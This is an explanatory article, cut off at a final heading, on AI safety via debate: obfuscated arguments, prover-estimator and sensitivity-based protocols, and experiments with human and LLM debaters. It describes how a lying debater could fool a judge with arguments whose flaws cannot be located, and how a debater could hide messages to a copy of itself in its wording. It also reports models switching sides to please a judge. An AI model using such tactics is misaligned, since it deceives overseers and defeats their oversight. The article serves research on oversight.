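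The liar then defends each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. If G stands for "if A, then F", the argument now has four steps:

| Step | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A" is true, then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then G | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then G" is true, then G | A is true and C is false |

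Exactly one of these cases must hold, so exactly one step is false. Each further round doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false, so after ten rounds there is one false step among 1,024.

If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, ten random checks will find it about 1% of the time. Finding it half the time would take 500 different checks, but a debate that follows a single branch makes only one.

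Outside formal logic, the liar looks for a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and must support the answer if the judge accepts it. After repeating this many times, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the answer easy to defend.

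The liar can do all this without working out which claims are true. Cross-examination adds little difficulty, since the liar can commit to every step and answer consistently. The person trying to refute the argument has to do nearly all the work.

### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They laid some out as trees, in which each claim rests on several others. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake. Checking every claim seemed to be the only way to find it.

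They also drew partial trees of two honest arguments for comparison. Each tree already contained about 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. Where the branches ended and the judge had to decide, the debaters barely disagreed. The largest gap was between nearly 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

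The scoring rule explains why the judge needs to be so sure. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the opponent gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic rule, the honest debater gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04 points, if the claim is true, and loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7 points, if it is false. The honest debater gains points on average only if the claim has more than about a 98.9% chance of being true.

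A long argument may be unreliable even if each step is almost certainly right. If an argument has 60 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99^60, or about 55%.

Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the problem in experiments. They had built several obfuscated arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had done this systematically. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where liars had plenty of easier ones. The RSA example proves that such arguments are possible, but it is much less certain how common they are in ordinary subjects.

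### Why honest arguments can look the same

If the judge rejected every long argument whose opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, a liar could defeat a long honest argument by saying the same about it. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument and two people who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, and so will almost every step in the obfuscated one.

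A debater can be honest even if their argument differs from the reasons that convinced them, because experts often can't explain those reasons to a layperson. A physicist may see the answer quickly using concepts learned from hundreds of problems. To persuade someone who lacks those concepts, the physicist has to build a much longer argument that doesn't rely on them, and may not be able to spot an error in it.

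Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw. A larger argument can also be trustworthy if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. For example, if a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks of a failed argument would find a wrong step at least 65% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate can establish only conclusions in a class called MA, which is much less than in the 2018 theorem. For problems in this class, one party can write out a complete proof, and another can check it in polynomial time using random numbers. The debaters might then just as well write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step.

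They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust. They saw two ways forward. One was to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, as later protocols such as prover-estimator debate try to do. The other was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each answer through debate.

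### Would an honest argument's flaws be easier to find?

Barnes and Christiano point out a weakness in their RSA example. The proof that the primality test works is fairly short, so finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. If the opponent can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one, but failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that the number is prime. An honest debater could explain this difference to the judge and win.

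In other subjects, the debaters could hold a separate debate about whether an argument is the kind in which someone would have found a flaw. Barnes and Christiano's discussion with readers describes this as the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. A physicist may feel from experience that one approach is clean and another will get messy, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her if it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Judges in scalable oversight will often have the same problem.

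A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge understands, so that each can quote the other's unsupported claims. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate might run in practice. But the approach works only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was supposed to handle much longer ones.

### Demski's assumption about bad arguments

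In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski gives a different case for debate. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad. A false defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too. If debaters can find these defeaters, the ones who lie should lose.

To encourage this, Demski proposes scoring each turn separately. A debater gains one point for apparently refuting the previous statement, and the debater whose statement was refuted loses two. Losing only one would not be enough. If the debate has a probability p of ending after each turn, a lie that wins a point now and is sure to be refuted if the debate continues would be worth

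1 − (1 − p) = p,

which is more than nothing. With a loss of two points, the lie is worth 1 − 2(1 − p), which is negative as long as p is below one half.

The larger loss also makes honest debaters more cautious. Refuting a lie is worthwhile only if success is more than twice as likely as being refuted in turn. Demski therefore estimates that lying "had better be more than twice as hard as telling the truth". A general guarantee would require even the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

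Obfuscated arguments can satisfy Demski's assumption and still succeed. The liar's argument about RSA-2048 has a defeater, which is one of the number's factors. This factor is about 300 digits long, and anyone with a computer can check it with one division, but nobody can find it. For debate to work, the honest debater must be able to find a defeater with the time and computing power available.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that if true arguments also have convincing but false defeaters, no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is the only stable outcome. An honest debater might even let a lie stand for fear of losing two points. Demski agreed, and relied instead on the weaker assumption that convincing lies exist but are harder to find during training. He admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this assumption, and that relying on it weakened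 his case for the scoring rule.

Demski also gave an example of a liar who evades refutation. One debater proves that 2 + 2 = 4 in a few small steps. The liar says 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. When asked which step of the opponent's proof is wrong, the liar says it would take too long to find and asks the same question in return. The liar can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by appealing to 2 + 4 = 7, and continue like this forever.

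A limit on the number of rounds can stop this liar, provided the judge also examines the honest debater's proof, because that proof soon reaches statements simple enough to check and the liar's argument never does. The limit doesn't stop an obfuscated argument, which also ends in simple statements, nearly all of them true.

Demski restricts his claim to questions whose answers have short explanations. For instance, a short route through a hundred cities may be very hard to find, but an opponent can refute a false claim about a route's length by pointing to one wrong distance. The opponent can find the mistake because there are only a hundred distances to check.

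## Debate rules with proofs for debaters of limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters who could find any flaw, however much computing it took. The obfuscated argument is an example of what can go wrong without that assumption. Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have looked for rules under which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. They have published three main sets of rules, each with a proof. All three rely on a judge who can answer small questions but is too slow to answer many.

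### Doubly-efficient debate

In a doubly-efficient debate, neither the judge nor the honest debater has to do much work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider tasks that come with written instructions, such as a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps are mechanical. Others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict what people would say at those steps, and only the judge asks actual people. The simplest version has three rules:

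1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person if necessary. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

An honest Alice only has to do the task. An honest Bob does it too and looks for where Alice's results go wrong. If the task takes T steps, each of them needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, only slightly more than the task itself. The judge checks one step, however long the task is. A liar with unlimited computing power does no better than a weak one, because a false result must contain a wrong step and an honest Bob will find it.

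In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" and left experiments to settle the question. In slides about their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a requirement that the rules should meet. They prove that refuting a lie takes a limited amount of work, and that a lie cannot win however much work goes into it.

### When human answers vary

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human answers as random. At each step that needs a human answer, Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. She and Bob then each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer counts as yes.

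The result is random as long as at least one debater picks a number at random, so a liar can't arrange a long run of convenient outcomes, as a liar could under the 2018 rules.

Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. Suppose she gave a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one of the caffeine studies. The judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

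Small errors in many probabilities could still add up, so the proof uses a number K to limit their combined effect. If no human answer's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result is off by at most K points. K is small for an average over many people, because a small error in each answer barely changes the average. It is large for the question of whether an odd number of people said yes, because changing any one answer reverses the result.

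The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², however long the task is. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published rules bring this to about 20 million answers about the disputed step. The honest debater is then guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, so the judge has to repeat the debate and go with the majority. With 101 repetitions, the honest debater would win the majority about 98% of the time.

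### The whole argument in writing

The main drawback is that Alice must write out every step in a form a person could check. For a large program, she would have to explain how and why each piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on this work, explains why that may be impossible. A model may answer a question quickly using a shortcut it learned from a vast amount of data, while an argument that a person could check might be as long as the data. If the model needs a million steps and the argument a person could check needs the square of that, Alice has to write out a trillion steps.

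Alice could instead write a short argument whose steps only a model can judge, and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the short argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 simpler ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob has to know which of the short argument's 1,000 steps is wrong. If each step is a claim that a huge number has no factor in a certain range, he can't tell, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

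*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy gives a wrong answer, Bob can prove it, because he knows the factors.

This works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows and which Alice can't distinguish from real ones. The post describes a puzzle for which it is hard to produce even one question with a known answer. The puzzle is based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is very hard to reverse. A reader pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew a useful way to express this condition mathematically.

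### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate deals with the problem by no longer asking Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, builds the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely its parts are to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the rules, which in simplified form are:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's probability.
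2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains points if his new probabilities show an error in the direction she named, and loses points if they show the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with it from step 2.
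6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses points depending on whether she was right about Bob's error.

Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. By his account, each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all 100 are true, which agrees with his view that the main claim is false.

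Alice must now pick a subclaim and say how Bob's 99% is wrong. Suppose a person will judge it next and she says 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 points if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice also earns nothing on average by saying that 99% is too high. Under the older rules, Bob lost this kind of debate because he couldn't find the false subclaim. Under the new rules, Alice can't profit from that subclaim because she can't find it either.

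### Bob's probabilities

Real arguments won't usually have such a neat structure, so the proof has to show that Bob can find suitable probabilities for any argument. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice can tell his probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, she can barely tell the two apart on average. Bob can reproduce the adjustments by repeatedly using Alice's own abilities, so he doesn't need to be much more powerful than she is.

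Nobody can carry out this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The theorem proves that a good enough Bob exists, but training still has to find him by some other method.

Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. If Alice splits each claim into q subclaims, his work contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof therefore works only if Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims at a time.

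Bob must also have access to what Alice knows. When a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or very similar ones. If Alice were a much stronger model, he said, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### True arguments that fail

Bob can use the same method to lie. Suppose Alice defends a true claim that depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob says the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim. Even though Alice knows that every subclaim is true, she can gain only 0.01 points by challenging any one of his estimates.

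Bob gives the same probabilities here as for the obfuscated argument, and the subclaim a person checks at the end is almost always true in both cases. The rules can't reliably separate the two, so they reject both.

An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on such small errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this property stability and measures it with a number ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if

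change in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε. For 100 subclaims that all have to be true, ρ is 100, so errors of one percentage point each can completely reverse the conclusion. Now suppose Alice says that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. Bob can therefore deny the conclusion outright only if he is about 25 points off on at least some of the studies. In this case ρ is 4.

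If Bob lies, he then has to make an error large enough for Alice to challenge. She follows his largest error from one round to the next, and the points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each time. When Bob gives an honest estimate, or a person judges the last claim, she gains more than she has lost so far.

If Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points after d rounds of splitting. If she answers only a share s of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can limit her expected score to about s/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who is always right can expect at least 1/256 of a point, while such a Bob can limit one who is right half the time to about 1/512.

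Bob can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable, so a lack of stability makes the rules reject true claims but doesn't make them accept false ones. True claims that depend on mathematical proofs are an obvious example, because one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

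Alice can sometimes find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. For example, she could support a program with many overlapping tests, so that her case survives if a few of them turn out to be poor. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving say that, under the definition of stability they were using then, a stable argument always exists when there is enough independent evidence. They leave open whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that share one faulty data set, for instance, would look stronger than they are.

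### An error in the main theorem

That earlier definition was wrong, and so was the main theorem based on it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, dated 23 July 2026, lists them among its authors.

The original definition limited errors in the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected one limits errors in the probability of each subclaim taken alone. These errors can differ greatly in size. If 100 subclaims are all true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true, each probability is off by one percentage point. But if the first 99 are true, his claim implies that the last is false, so his conditional probability for it is off by 100 percentage points.

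### Does this solve the obfuscated argument problem?

Barnes praised the first version's technical work but thought its title was misleading. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said the rules don't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. A judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one, but would then have rejected honest arguments too.

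Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked Barnes why she didn't consider the result more important. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their minds significantly, unless they already saw the problem as one of losing true claims. She replied that she had always seen it that way. Irving agreed with her original comment. The corrected version still has the title she objected to, though in its abstract the rules only "mitigate" the problem.

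The result improves on simply rejecting suspicious arguments, because the new rules let Alice win with a long argument if it is stable, and Bob can't stop her by lying. But the physics debates suggest that people often reach true conclusions through unstable arguments, or at least can't easily find stable ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

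Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to build or because most of what debaters know has a short and stable justification. The second was that someone might find rules for identifying cases where debaters would have noticed any flaw, as with the proof that the primality test works.

### A debate about 99 papers

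Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same kinds of argument with simpler rules. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He checks how easily errors could change the conclusion, then picks a subclaim at random:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to the claim by a rule that everyone has accepted, such as a majority vote.
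2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers (at least 50) are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without knowing which ones she is lying about, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of picking a lie.

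If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one lie may be enough, and Bob's chance of picking it is 2%.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

In this example, ρ is one divided by Bob's chance of picking a lie. Li and colleagues round ρ to 4 for the case of 66 papers, which is the exact value when Alice has two thirds of a very large number of papers on her side.

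For other rules of combination, some subclaims may matter more than others, so Bob has to check those more often. He gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 over any set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if they were all reversed. He chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest total, ρ, and then picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ.

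If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her lies would change it, so the lies have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so any 17 add up to 1 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Complexity theorists already knew this quantity as fractional block sensitivity, and it is the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

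### The cost of more rounds

When Bob picks a lie, Alice has to defend it with another false argument, in which he again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie. After d rounds, the chance that he has caught her is at least 1/ρ^d.

If Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims for three rounds, the full argument ends in 99^3 = 970,299 small claims. With ρ = 4, Bob's chance of exposing a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 4^3, or 1 in 64, so he would have a 95% chance of exposing it within about 190 debates. If every majority were as narrow as 50 out of 99, a 95% chance would take about 374,000 debates.

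Alice might therefore win 63 out of 64 debates while lying. But an honest debater never loses if the judge is always right and the debater's argument is within the sensitivity limit, so under those conditions a single loss is enough to reject Alice's claim.

The proof depends on the judge being perfect. If the judge made a mistake in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would lose about two of the 190, and a liar might lose only about five. Telling the two apart reliably would take many more debates.

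Li and colleagues' rules have three advantages over prover-estimator debate. Their guarantee covers each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions, so that method may still fail on some of them. Following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so researchers would have to train him repeatedly to keep up with her. Bob also no longer has to consider every combination of answers, about 6 × 10^29 for 99 papers.

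The two sets of rules accept the same kinds of argument. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100 under both, so true arguments like this still fail unless the limit on ρ is very high.

### Why better rules may not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the small claims at the end are different. To reach the right verdict with an error rate of at most e, Bob and the judge together must check at least

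(1 − 2e) × ρ^d

of those small claims. For ρ = 4, three rounds and a 5% error rate, this comes to 58. The limit holds even if Bob is honest, can see the whole argument and can ask Alice anything he likes.

If Bob and the judge make fewer checks, there is always some set of claims that they will probably miss and that would reverse the conclusion if false. Alice could lie about exactly those claims. In a fragile argument, this set can be very small.

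Doubly-efficient debate does not break this limit, even though the judge checks only one step, because the limit also includes the cases in which Bob predicts what a person would say. In doubly-efficient debate, he may have to do that for the whole argument.

The proof assumes that Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers. Some of the most powerful results in complexity theory avoid this kind of limit by using the code of the program that produces the answers. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with people, since it would amount to reading the code for human judgement. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption, or for a way to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

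In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replace the two debaters with a single prover, who can convince the judge if either errors in a small share of the human answers can't change the result or the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. According to Li and colleagues, the condition about errors is a special case of low sensitivity. For example, if it takes errors in at least 10% of the answers to change a result, ρ is at most 10. The algebraic condition does get around Li and colleagues' limit, but there is little reason to expect human judgements to meet it.

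### From a theorem to a safe system

The UK government's AI Security Institute has sketched how debate could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) write that debate would also need exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Together, these are meant to ensure that training rewards the behaviour people want.

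Exploration guarantees are assurances that training will try enough strategies. They matter because a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will find it. In prover-estimator debate, training also has to find a good strategy for Bob, the estimator, and the procedure in the proof can't be used for that.

Human input is a problem for all three sets of rules because each treats people's answers as the standard of truth. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always found claims with a positive tone more probable. Alice could word her subclaims to exploit this, and Bob would have to either disagree with the judge or contradict himself. Irving replied that such a bias could make the outcome unsafe even if the judge examined every branch of the argument. He was especially worried about AI systems that do safety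 research, because people like to believe new safety methods will work.

Many tasks have more than one correct answer, so even with a perfect judge, a debater can choose one that serves some other aim. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by inserting a few key phrases into laws he drafted. The legislators who passed them didn't realize how much power they were giving him. An equally skilled opponent could have explained what the phrases did, but this would have helped only if the debate had been about who gained power. If the question had been whether the law would get parks built, Moses could have answered truthfully and won.

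A debater can also use choices that don't affect the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* mentions that debaters might hide information in their subclaims. If Alice can choose between two equally good wordings at 20 points in an argument, she can write about a million versions of it. She could use her choice of version to send a message to another copy of herself, and every statement in the argument would still be true.

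## Tests of debate with people and existing models

The proofs assume that debaters play well and that the judge rarely makes mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have tested debate with ordinary people or existing language models as debaters and judges. None of these debaters had trained by playing the game. The models followed written instructions, and the people relied on experience they already had.

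Most tests compare debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters usually give the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human ratings.

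### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The early tests used hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write a convincing case for an answer the experimenters had picked, right or wrong. Reading a case for each side did not help judges who hadn't read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

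Michael's team had more success with experienced debaters and longer exchanges. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer to a question about a science fiction story and the other defended a plausible wrong one. Both debaters could read the story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge saw only the quoted parts of the story, about 3.5% of it on average, and decided when to end the debate.

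Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave language models a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again with assigned sides and verified quotations. The debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one.

| Study | Debaters or advisers | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
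| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael's judges took no separate test without help, but most began close to 50–50. One debater always had the right answer, so the judges' accuracy with debate is also the share of debates the honest side won.

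Consultancy did worse than you would expect from its 74% accuracy. Michael's team scored judges with a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes and deducts a little for each extra round. Judges who questioned a human adviser averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they could have got by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

Michael and colleagues also mention that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, which is a direct sign that lying took more work. The software showed the judge neither speech until both were ready, so that the delay wouldn't reveal who was lying. Dishonest debaters also lost more often, but the study doesn't establish that the extra work was the reason.

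The honest side's advantage seemed to grow with the debaters' skill. When people replaced GPT-4 as debaters, the judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, though the difference could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues had 20 versions of four models debate each other and used their wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it argued for the right answer. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

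### Quotations that a liar can't fake

A judge who can't read the story depends on the debaters for every fact in it. If they could say anything, a liar could invent a version of the story that made the wrong answer right, and the judge couldn't tell. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can show verified evidence.

Their software compares each quotation with the text, and the judge is told to trust only those that match. These rules make lying harder, because a liar has to search the story for real sentences that mislead out of context, while an honest debater can often quote the sentences that show why the answer is right. The rules of the 2018 digit game similarly prevented both players from faking pixels.

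Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered, using GPT-4 Turbo as debaters and judge. The judge became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, because lying was easier. It was most accurate when they could only quote, so the arguments, which are supposed to expose lies, on balance helped the liars.

More rounds didn't help the model judges either; they did best after one or two. Because the debaters spoke simultaneously, they could answer each other only from the second round, so this result suggests that refutation contributed little. More persuasive debaters also tended to use more verified quotations, so the honest side's growing advantage may partly reflect skill at finding the right passage.

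Debate may be useful for real tasks that come with a text debaters can quote, such as a program's source code or a set of medical records. But the results are weak evidence about questions where the judge has no trusted source to check claims against.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports debates on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The experimenters assigned the sides, and Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both.

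Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on the judge and on whether there was a hidden article. On the text tasks, the results were:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden article | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
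| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The questions about images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, showed no clear difference. On the tasks with an article, every judge did best by simply reading it.

All the debaters that Kenton and colleagues compared were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive. It did not clearly grow when nothing was hidden, so the encouraging trend Khan found may not extend far beyond stories with quotations.

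Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their best judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the liar's mistake, but the judge failed to use the information, so the liar won even though the lie was easy enough to refute. The other 12 came from a set of questions about common misconceptions. In half of them, the liar won by reading an ambiguous question in a way that suited its answer, much as the liars in the physics debates had done.

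Consultancy is easy to beat if the adviser is wrong half the time. When Kenton and colleagues counted only cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen, the adviser was right 84% of the time on text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, so a judge could match that accuracy by always agreeing. Adding an opponent helped judges notice when the adviser had chosen wrongly, but also made them reject more of its right answers. On these tasks, the strongest judge was about as accurate with an opponent as without one, while weaker judges were less accurate with an opponent.

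### Models that argue against their own beliefs

A debater that defends a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before asking them to debate. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently.

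The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own beliefs, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The judge saw the same question as the debaters, with no text hidden from it. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured persuasion instead of accuracy.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

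The judge's own opinions may explain much of the result. When different models debated the same question, with the speeches in either order, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Most models would probably agree on many of the dilemmas, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. A model that argues for cheating is then arguing against the judge's opinion as well as its own, and may lose for that reason even if it finds the case easy to make.

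The researchers also asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat more often preferred the argument against the model's belief on clarity, relevance and use of evidence. In debates, models also attacked the opponent more when they argued against their own beliefs.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more mental effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that findings about people apply directly to models. Another possible explanation is that an unpopular position needs more support. The experiment didn't measure reasoning time or length, so it doesn't show whether the models worked harder. Either way, a judge who rewards the better-looking argument would often reward the model for saying something it doesn't believe.

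Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge who would probably disagree with its belief. In one case, the model believed in doing one's duty and the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched from their own belief to the side the judge would like, but rarely did so when they knew nothing about the judge. The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their answers in the hope that the truth will be the best choice, but these models seem to have chosen what they expected the judge to want to hear.

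When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings. Kovařík and Carey had suggested using this kind of comparison to warn when a debate isn't tracking the truth. Kenton's team found no significant difference between simultaneous and turn-based debates, so the second speaker's advantage may depend on the questions or the judge.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

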